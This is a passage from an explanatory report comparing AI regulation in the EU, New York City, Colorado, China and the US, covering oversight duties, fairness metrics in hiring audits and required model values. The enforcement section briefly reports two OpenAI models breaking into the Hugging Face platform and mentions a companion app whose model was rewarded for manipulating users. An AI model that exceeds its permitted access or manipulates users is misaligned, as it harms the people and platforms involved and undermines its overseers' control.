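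Article 14 requires human oversight. The provider must design the software so that an official can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily), override its output and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The duty protects dignity by keeping a person answerable for the decision, but an official who has three minutes per file and a manager who asks about every disagreement is likely to approve the software's output. An inspector can check that the override button works, but finding out whether officials feel free to press it would take interviews, or at least a record of how often they disagree with the software and what happens when they do.

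The city must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before it first uses the software. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how officials will supervise the system, and what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale, of the results. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Other private companies, such as a supermarket that uses AI to reject job applicants, don't have to do an assessment.

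*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026 and asked for comments by 15 January 2027. The Digital Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of the assessments they already prepare under data protection law. This saves work, but privacy is only one of the rights at stake when a family loses its housing benefit.

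A completed form may be a weak proxy for respecting rights, because Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the city has to drop its plan. A careful official and a cynical one could file much the same document. But the form does create evidence, and national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the city wrote that wrongly flagged families would get an answer within a week, and they waited four months, the assessment could be used against it.

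### Technical standards and the people who write them

A provider can't test software against words like "acceptable" risk or "appropriate" accuracy, so the Act relies on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but once the EU has listed one in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

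The housing benefit software shows how an engineering specification can turn into a moral choice. Suppose 100,000 people claim and 1,000 of them are ineligible. On a sensitive setting, the software flags 90 percent of the ineligible claims and 5 percent of the eligible ones, which makes 900 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones. On a cautious setting, it flags 60 percent and 1 percent, which makes 600 correct flags and 990 wrong ones. The sensitive setting catches 300 more ineligible claims but wrongly flags 3,960 more eligible ones, about 13 for each extra catch. No measurement can show whether that trade is fair. A technical standard that required a high detection rate would favour the sensitive setting, and one that limited false alarms would favour the cautious one. Requiring overall accuracy would be worse than either, because software that never flagged anybody would be right 99 percent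 of the time, compared with 98.6 percent for the cautious setting and about 95 percent for the sensitive one.

CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies, draft the standards through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The national bodies send delegations and cast the final votes. Most of the experts are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which favours companies large enough to spare an engineer for years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Consumer organisations and trade unions can take part but have no vote.

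The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made the main objection in 2021, when the Act was still a draft. They expected much of the real rule-making to happen in these committees, whose members know little about fundamental rights and cannot be removed by voters. The arrangement is less troubling for most products. A committee on lifts, for example, can study how cables fail, and nearly everyone shares its goal of preventing falls. People have no similar agreement about how many honest claimants a city may investigate.

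Defenders of the system reply that the Commission defines what it wants from a standard and can refuse to list one that falls short, and that national governments and the European Parliament can object to one. Courts also have some control. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest required free access to several that people previously had to buy. A provider may also prove compliance without following a standard, although a small firm is unlikely to choose this more expensive route.

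Standardising only the process, as another reply suggests, would take the moral choices away from the committees but hand them to the company selling the software, which is even less accountable to the claimants. Such a standard might tell the provider to choose a measure of error, give reasons and record the result, without setting a number. A legislature or a public agency would be a better place to settle the few plainly moral questions, such as the balance between missed cases and false accusations, and engineers could specify the tests. The Commission could do this through the "common specifications" that the Act lets it adopt when suitable harmonised standards are missing.

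The committees are behind schedule and missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the first texts. In explaining the Digital Omnibus, the European Union says that delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities made the high-risk duties unworkable on their original date.

### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems by sixteen months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products. It also stopped the Act from applying directly to most machinery and left the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law.

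| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those models, and duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | The two added bans, and machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems that were on the market before August |
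| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring, credit and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The benefit software could therefore run for more than three years before the high-risk requirements apply to it.

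A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum for failing to mark AI output as €15 million or 3 percent, and the same figures apply to breaches of most high-risk duties. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A companion app company with 100 employees and a turnover of €40 million could be fined at most €2.8 million for manipulating its users.

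Enforcement has barely started, and no authority appears to have fined anyone under the Act yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the Commission sent questions about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies on 1 September 2026. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, according to Uuk. One incident had already embarrassed the regulators in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

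Staffing is a large part of the problem. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 people when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National governments, which are responsible for most high-risk systems, are further behind. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their contact point (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). People can now complain directly to the AI Office about systems it oversees, and whistleblowers can use a confidential channel. The whistleblower channel may matter more for a case like the companion app, since the company's employees know what it rewarded the model for.

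### Too vague to follow, or too rigid to last

Critics say the Act is too vague for companies to follow and too rigid to remain workable as technology changes. Good evidence supports both criticisms, though mostly for different parts of the Act.

According to heise online's *AI Act in practice*, operators are uncertain which practices the Act prohibits and which it merely treats as high-risk, because it leaves important terms such as "subliminal techniques", "vulnerabilities" and "significant harm" undefined. The Commission's guidelines on the eight bans run to more than 130 pages, but they are not binding and repeatedly end in a case-by-case assessment. Guidelines on what counts as high-risk were due under the Act by February 2026 but were still a draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The EU itself partly conceded that the Act was vague when it rewrote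 the definition of "safety component" in the Omnibus because the old one was not clear enough for providers to apply.

The Omnibus is also the best evidence on whether the Act is too rigid. Less than two years after the Act entered into force, the EU had to amend it because it set a starting date for duties that depended on unfinished technical standards. The original list of bans also missed nudification apps, and the Commission can't add to that list on its own. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators had to add one before the Act passed, after systems like ChatGPT became popular. Still, the Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to publication, which is quick for EU legislation. The Commission can also add uses to the high-risk list by itself, unless Parliament or the member states object.

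The Act's vague parts have adapted better to new technology. The manipulation ban can apply to companion chatbots without amendment, although the drafters wrote its first version before most people had heard of them. The ban on nudification apps is much easier to follow, but it came into force only after the apps had spread widely. This is roughly the trade-off that Kaplow describes, and it supports leaving some of the bans vague.

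Vagueness seems the more serious problem for now, because vague rules normally become clearer through decided cases, and the manipulation ban has applied for almost two years without a prominent one. A careful company may drop a harmless feature, while a careless one waits to see whether anyone objects to its pleading chatbot. Providers would probably learn more from one published decision setting out the evidence against a companion app than from another hundred pages of guidance. In November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society groups, was discussing whether to advise on AI companions.

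## Hiring algorithms in New York City and Colorado: turning fairness into a number

New York City has regulated hiring software since July 2023, whereas the European Union won't apply its duties for such software until December 2027. The city's law aims for fairness between applicants of different races and sexes, and it specifies the number employers must publish. Colorado passed a law with a similar aim in 2024, but that law required "reasonable care" and set no number. The legislature repealed that duty before it applied.

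### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to regulate automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores CVs or video interviews so that recruiters see only the top candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. An employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the results are public. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year without an audit could in theory cost an employer about $546,000.

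The law covers a tool only if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The law firm Proskauer notes that the final rules kept a narrow definition of this phrase. The employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it override a conclusion someone reached another way. If recruiters give the score the same weight as an interview, the law doesn't cover the tool, even if it scores every application.

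The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool selects. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor must do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

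A ratio of 0.70 would catch an American employment lawyer's attention, because federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat anything below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The city modelled its calculation on those guidelines but set no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.20, has complied with Local Law 144 and may keep using the tool. Applicants who suspect discrimination must take their claim to another agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, under another law. Local Law 144 makes employers measure and publish their ratios, and relies on embarrassment and the fear of lawsuits to change what they do.

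The ratio can also mislead when the pool is small, because chance alone can produce a low one. If a tool treated men and women alike and each group had 100 applicants, a gap as large as selecting 50 men and 35 women would appear about 4 percent of the time. With 20 applicants in each group, a gap as large as selecting 10 men and 7 women, which gives the same ratio of 0.70, would appear about 40 percent of the time.

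Comparing scores with the median can hide a gap in who gets interviewed. If a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median, the women's ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 75 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.33.

The data are also often incomplete, because applicants don't have to state their race or sex. The National Law Review notes that employers must publish how many people the calculation left out for this reason. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists the reliability of data and the inclusion of demographic groups among the problems met in building software for these audits. The required categories don't include age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules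 let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two honest auditors could examine the same tool quite differently.

### Why no single number measures fairness

The impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that selected applicants by tossing a coin would score close to 1.00 in a large pool. The city took the ratio from federal discrimination law but left out the second step, in which an employer with a low ratio can defend its test by showing that the test is related to the job.

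Measures that do take ability into account have a mathematical problem. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in group A but 25 in group B could do the job well. The groups' base rates, meaning their shares of capable applicants, are then 50 percent and 25 percent. A tool's precision is the share of the people it selects who are capable, and its true-positive rate is the share of capable applicants whom it selects. Suppose both are 0.8 in each group, so that the tool appears even-handed by these measures.

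In group A, the tool selects 0.8 × 50 = 40 capable people. They make up 80 percent of its selections, so it selects 50 people in all. The other 10 come from the group's 50 incapable applicants, so the false-positive rate, the share of incapable applicants whom the tool selects, is 10 / 50 = 20 percent. In group B, the tool selects 25 people, of whom 0.8 × 25 = 20 are capable. The other 5 come from the group's 75 incapable applicants, so the false-positive rate is 5 / 75 = 6.7 percent.

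The same steps work for any numbers. If *p* is the base rate, *v* the precision and *t* the true-positive rate, the tool correctly selects a share *tp* of the group and selects *tp* / *v* in all. Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by the incapable share, 1 − *p*, gives

false-positive rate = *t* × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

When *t* and *v* are the same for both groups, only the last factor can differ. It is 1 for group A and 1/3 for group B, so group A's false-positive rate is three times as high. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed more generally in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that if two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool can't have the same precision, true-positive rate and false-positive rate in both. The only exceptions are tools that never select an incapable person and tools that never select a capable one. Jon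 Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016.

The impact ratio also gives a different result from the other measures. The tool selects 50 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B, for a ratio of 0.50. Whenever precision and true-positive rate are each equal across the groups, the impact ratio equals the ratio of the two base rates.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Moral view behind making it equal |
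|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% | Groups should share opportunities in proportion to how many of their members apply |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | A recommendation should be equally reliable whoever it concerns |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | People who can do the job deserve the same chance of being chosen |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 6.7% | People who can't do the job should be equally likely to gain from a mistake |

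To raise group B's impact ratio to 0.80, the employer would have to select 40 applicants from the group instead of 25. If it picked the extra 15 at random from those the tool had rejected, about one of them would be capable, and precision in group B would fall from 80 percent to about 53 percent. Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to lower the cut-off score for one race or sex, so the employer would have to change the criteria the tool uses.

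Of the four measures, the true-positive rate seems the most important in hiring, because a capable person whom the software rejected has the clearest complaint. An incapable applicant has a much weaker complaint about missing out on a mistake in their favor. In the housing benefit software discussed earlier, a false positive wrongly accuses an honest family, so the false-positive rate probably matters most there. The right measure therefore depends on how a mistake affects people, and a law that prescribes one measure for every use would be wrong for some uses.

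The argument for equal selection rates depends on where the base rates come from. If fewer people in group B can do the job because they went to worse schools, an accurate tool carries that disadvantage into their working lives. The base rates may also be wrong, because employers usually judge who is capable from managers' ratings of past staff. If managers underrated people from group B, part of the gap between 50 and 25 percent comes from their prejudice. A tool could then have equal true-positive rates when measured against those ratings and still reject a larger share of capable applicants from group B than from group A.

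The impact ratio avoids that problem because it requires no judgement about who is capable. An auditor can also calculate it from a list of applicants and outcomes, whereas the true-positive rate requires knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, which nobody finds out. The city chose a proxy that auditors could measure, which is defensible as long as nobody takes a good ratio as proof that a tool is fair.

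### What researchers and state auditors found

Few employers published audits or notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

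These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. The other 373 may have used no such tool, used one but concluded that it didn't "substantially assist" their recruiters, or used a covered tool and ignored the law. An applicant looking at their websites can't tell which. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them. If 10 percent of the 373 used covered tools, about 37 broke the law and a third of all covered employers complied. If 60 percent did, about 224 broke it and 7 percent complied. The study's data are consistent with either possibility, which is why Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance".

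The same discretion makes the published ratios an unreliable guide to the market as a whole. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. This may be because most hiring tools treat groups fairly evenly, but employers with low ratios could also have avoided publishing them. An employer whose auditor calculated 0.55, the kind of employer that publication was supposed to put pressure on, could give the tool's score slightly less weight, decide that the law no longer applied and publish nothing.

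The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department had received two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to see what would happen to a complaint, only 3 reached the right place.

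The department could improve its telephone routing quickly, but it would still depend on complaints from people who don't know they have grounds to complain. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations by the employers an enforcer most needs to find, those that disclosed no AI use and posted no audit. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Separately, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

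A modest amendment would do more. The city could require every employer above a certain size to declare each year that it uses no hiring software, that it uses some but believes the law doesn't cover it, or that it uses a covered tool and has posted an audit. Failing to make the declaration would itself be a violation. Employers would still interpret the law in their own favour, but they would have to give their reasons in writing, and the department would have a list of doubtful cases to inspect.

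### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was much broader, covering AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, and legal or essential government services. Both the developer and the business using the system had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age, disability or limited English. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the act applied whether or not the discrimination was intended.

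Colorado's requirement of reasonable care is a standard in Kaplow's sense, while New York City's requirement is a rule. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.70 meets its duty in New York by publishing the ratio. In Colorado, the attorney general would have asked whether the gap was unlawful, whether the employer could have foreseen it, and what a careful employer would have done. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 might have lost if it had ignored an inexpensive way to close the gap, while one with 0.70 might have won if its tool predicted performance well and no fairer method predicted it nearly as well. Colorado's standard is closer to what most people mean by fairness, but an employer couldn't have known in advance whether it had met it.

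The act gave employers some certainty by presuming that they had taken reasonable care if they ran a risk management programme, assessed the system's impact every year, notified applicants, gave reasons for rejections and offered an appeal. The attorney general could still rebut this presumption. Like the EU's rights assessment, these steps are weak proxies, but they required somebody to look for discrimination. An employer that found discrimination had to report it to the attorney general within 90 days.

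Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes a simpler approach in Illinois. Since January 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment and required notice, but it doesn't prescribe a programme for avoiding discrimination.

### How Colorado replaced its act before it began

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act but worried that it could stifle innovation, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. He and other state leaders began calling for changes almost immediately, but the legislature twice failed to make them, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. In August 2025 it only delayed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI then challenged the act in federal court. On 27 April 2026 a court order blocked enforcement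 while the case was pending. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls it a temporary restraining order. A federal executive order against state AI laws added to the uncertainty.

By then, the legislature had two months to replace the blocked law before its starting date. Senators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May and passed its final version by 34 votes to 1. The House approved it by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Polk notes.

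Technology companies had argued that the 2024 act would impose heavy costs and drive businesses out of Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Their argument is most convincing for a small employer that buys hiring software from a vendor. It can't inspect the model and may hire too few people a year to calculate a meaningful ratio, yet it would have owed a duty that no court had yet defined. Discrimination was also already illegal. The new act makes clear that using an automated tool is no defence, and a court must divide fault between the developer and the employer according to each one's share in the violation.

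But disclosure can't fully replace the duty of care, because discrimination by software usually shows up only in a pattern across many people. A woman rejected by the tool can learn which data it used about her and correct an error, but she can't see that it selected 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women. The employer and the vendor have that information, but the new act doesn't require either of them to look at it. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill repeals significant portions of the original law.

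Even so, there was little open opposition by the end. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records that the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association testified in favour at a Senate hearing. Consumer Reports and the state's Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments, but nobody who spoke opposed the bill outright. Civil rights groups may have preferred a weaker law that could take effect to a stronger one that a court had blocked.

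The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives people rights in their own cases. An employer must give notice before an automated tool materially influences a decision about an applicant. If the applicant is turned down, the employer has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, consider the underlying evidence and not default to the software's output. These requirements are more exact than the EU's wording on human oversight, but the employer must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a standard that different decision-makers may interpret differently. If an employer rejects 10,000 people, 5 percent ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 167 hours, or roughly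 one month of work for one employee.

New York's coverage problem could easily recur in Colorado. An employer that decides its tool doesn't "materially influence" decisions will send no notices, and its applicants won't know to object. The attorney general's first draft rules, published in August 2026, presumed material influence in certain circumstances and offered two versions of how a business could rebut the presumption. One factor was whether the human decision-maker had authority to reach a different decision after an independent review. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the second version would make it easier for businesses to argue that their current tools fall outside the act.

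Both sides were still asking for changes in October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for a narrower presumption and at least twelve months to prepare after the final rules come out. Crenshaw also objected that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" was not binding. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

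The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*). Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce its disclosure duties and consumer rights, and until 2030 a business will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the first budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of an additional full-time position.

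## China's required values and the US demand for neutral models

China and the United States have both told developers which values a model's answers must respect. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, US federal agencies were ordered to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The US requirement applies only to government purchases.

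### From twelve values to 31 risks

The Chinese Communist Party has promoted twelve "core socialist values" since 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies wrote them into the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. An engineer can't test a chatbot for harmony, and a party official and a dissident could both endorse "democracy" while disagreeing about almost everything it requires.

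Regulators therefore needed a proxy. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) required providers to assess their models and submit the results when they filed a service with the authorities. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China (2025) then issued a national technical standard of the same name, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

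The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under the heading of core socialist values, including inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, undermining national unity, and promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, for example by sex, age or belief. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as revealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. An earlier draft of the list generally matched China's existing rules for online content, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The twelve core socialist values are things to promote, but the standard turns them into eight kinds of content to avoid, so a model can pass without promoting friendliness, which is one of the twelve.

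Testing starts with the training data. The provider samples each source and may not use one if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week. The finished model then faces three tests:

| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers |
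| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Without the limit on refusals, a model could pass by declining every question about politics. The bank of questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

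These numbers are less strict than they look. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on inciting subversion, so a random draw of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and made no other mistake would score 97.5 percent. Chinese officials seem very unlikely to let such a model reach the public, so their discretion probably matters more than the pass mark. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also test models themselves. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company failed its first attempt for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the whole process took months.

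In Kaplow's terms, the 90 percent threshold is a rule, while the test of whether an answer "harms the national image" is a standard. If a user asks about youth unemployment and the accurate figure is embarrassingly high, the provider has to guess whether an official would consider the figure harmful, and the safe choice is to leave it out. The technical standard is voluntary, and its translators at Georgetown University doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But the Interim Measures are binding and let the authorities order a provider to correct or suspend its service.

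### The American test and its several versions

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the American order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its principle of truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its principle of ideological neutrality forbids them to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Trump's main example was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers.

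The order also forbids developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. A vendor can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user types anything. A developer could therefore sell a slanted model fairly safely if it published the instructions that caused the slant. It is less clear how the order applies to a slant that the model unintentionally picked up from its training data. Such a slant doesn't breach the ban on intentional encoding, but a model that has it is hardly a "neutral" tool. Chinese regulators avoid this problem by testing the model's answers, whatever the developer intended.

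Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. His memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires vendors to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests. The memo restates the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

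Agencies have since written different versions. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) prohibits a model from systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior". The contractor must test for bias and correct what the government finds. If it doesn't do so in time, the department can withhold payment or stop using parts of the system.

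The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, softened its AI contract clause over successive drafts. The March 2026 draft named DEI as a dogma, and the June draft dropped the reference, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, but the government may still test it for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

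One day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates based on the original principles and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells the same model to all three agencies might have to keep it neutral between viewpoints for the Energy Department, make reasonable efforts at accuracy for the GSA, and meet whatever terms the Pentagon's buyers choose from the templates.

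### Whether neutrality is itself a value judgement

If a federal employee asks why the planet is warming, an accurate model will attribute most of the warming to burning fossil fuels, which disfavours the viewpoint that the warming is natural. Giving both views equal space would be neutral in the Energy Department's sense, but it would mislead the employee. To apply the clause sensibly, the department has to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values, and political opponents often disagree about which is which. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released on the same day as the order, recommended deleting references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from a federal guide to AI risks.

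Both Vought and the Energy Department mention prompt pairs as a way to test neutrality. A tester might ask a model to argue for stricter immigration limits, then for looser ones, and compare the answers for length, quality and willingness to help. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. It rated its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed in 94 percent of pairs and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent, although a Claude model did the grading. The method is useful, but whoever chooses the pairs has to judge which moral questions are still open. It is reasonable to include immigration and leave out slavery, for example, because few people would call a model biased for arguing against slavery more willingly than for it.

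The order's treatment of DEI gives critics a simpler argument. The order defines DEI to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and it names no ideology from the right. Some claims about those concepts are political, but social scientists can test others, such as the claim that employers treat identical CVs differently when the names suggest different races. A model that avoided such research to look neutral would be less truthful.

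Four civil society groups argued in August 2026 that the GSA's principles were technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse (EPIC, 2026). Contractors had commercial objections, and a trade coalition told the GSA that companies reselling someone else's model can't guarantee its neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation accepted that the government should test models for bias, but thought "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The same article reports that other critics were more relieved by the final text.

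The order's defenders can reply that the government isn't telling anyone what to publish. Trump's order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, but has a duty as a buyer not to pay for ones that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. A tax office that used a partisan chatbot would be paying for it with money from taxpayers on both sides. The order also gives vendors latitude in how they comply and reasonable time to correct a breach before they have to pay for removing a model. People still expect judges and civil servants to try to be neutral, even though perfect neutrality may be impossible, and can often recognise a gross failure.

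This is a good reply to the claim that neutrality is meaningless, but a weaker one to the fear of misuse, because a company that can't afford to maintain a separate model for the government may change the one it sells to everybody. The June draft of the GSA clause also let the government test models unannounced, with benchmarks it need not disclose in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Vendors had to guess what officials meant by bias, much as the company in Hangzhou did. Dropping the reference to DEI made the requirement more neutral but also vaguer.

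### What political requirements do to answers

The clearest evidence concerns Chinese models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama models refused less than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

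Comparing countries can't isolate the effect of the law, because Chinese developers also train on text from a Chinese internet that censors have filtered. A model might avoid a subject because its training data contains little about it. Pan and Xu checked this by asking the questions in Chinese and English. The language made less difference than where the developer was based, which suggests that companies' choices explain much of the gap. The limit on refusals in China's technical standard doesn't seem to stop models from avoiding subjects, probably because providers build their own banks of questions that a model should answer and can leave out the most dangerous ones.

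In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The AI Action Plan had called for such tests. The result fits Pan and Xu's, but the centre had a political reason to look for Chinese bias and no similar instruction to look for American bias.

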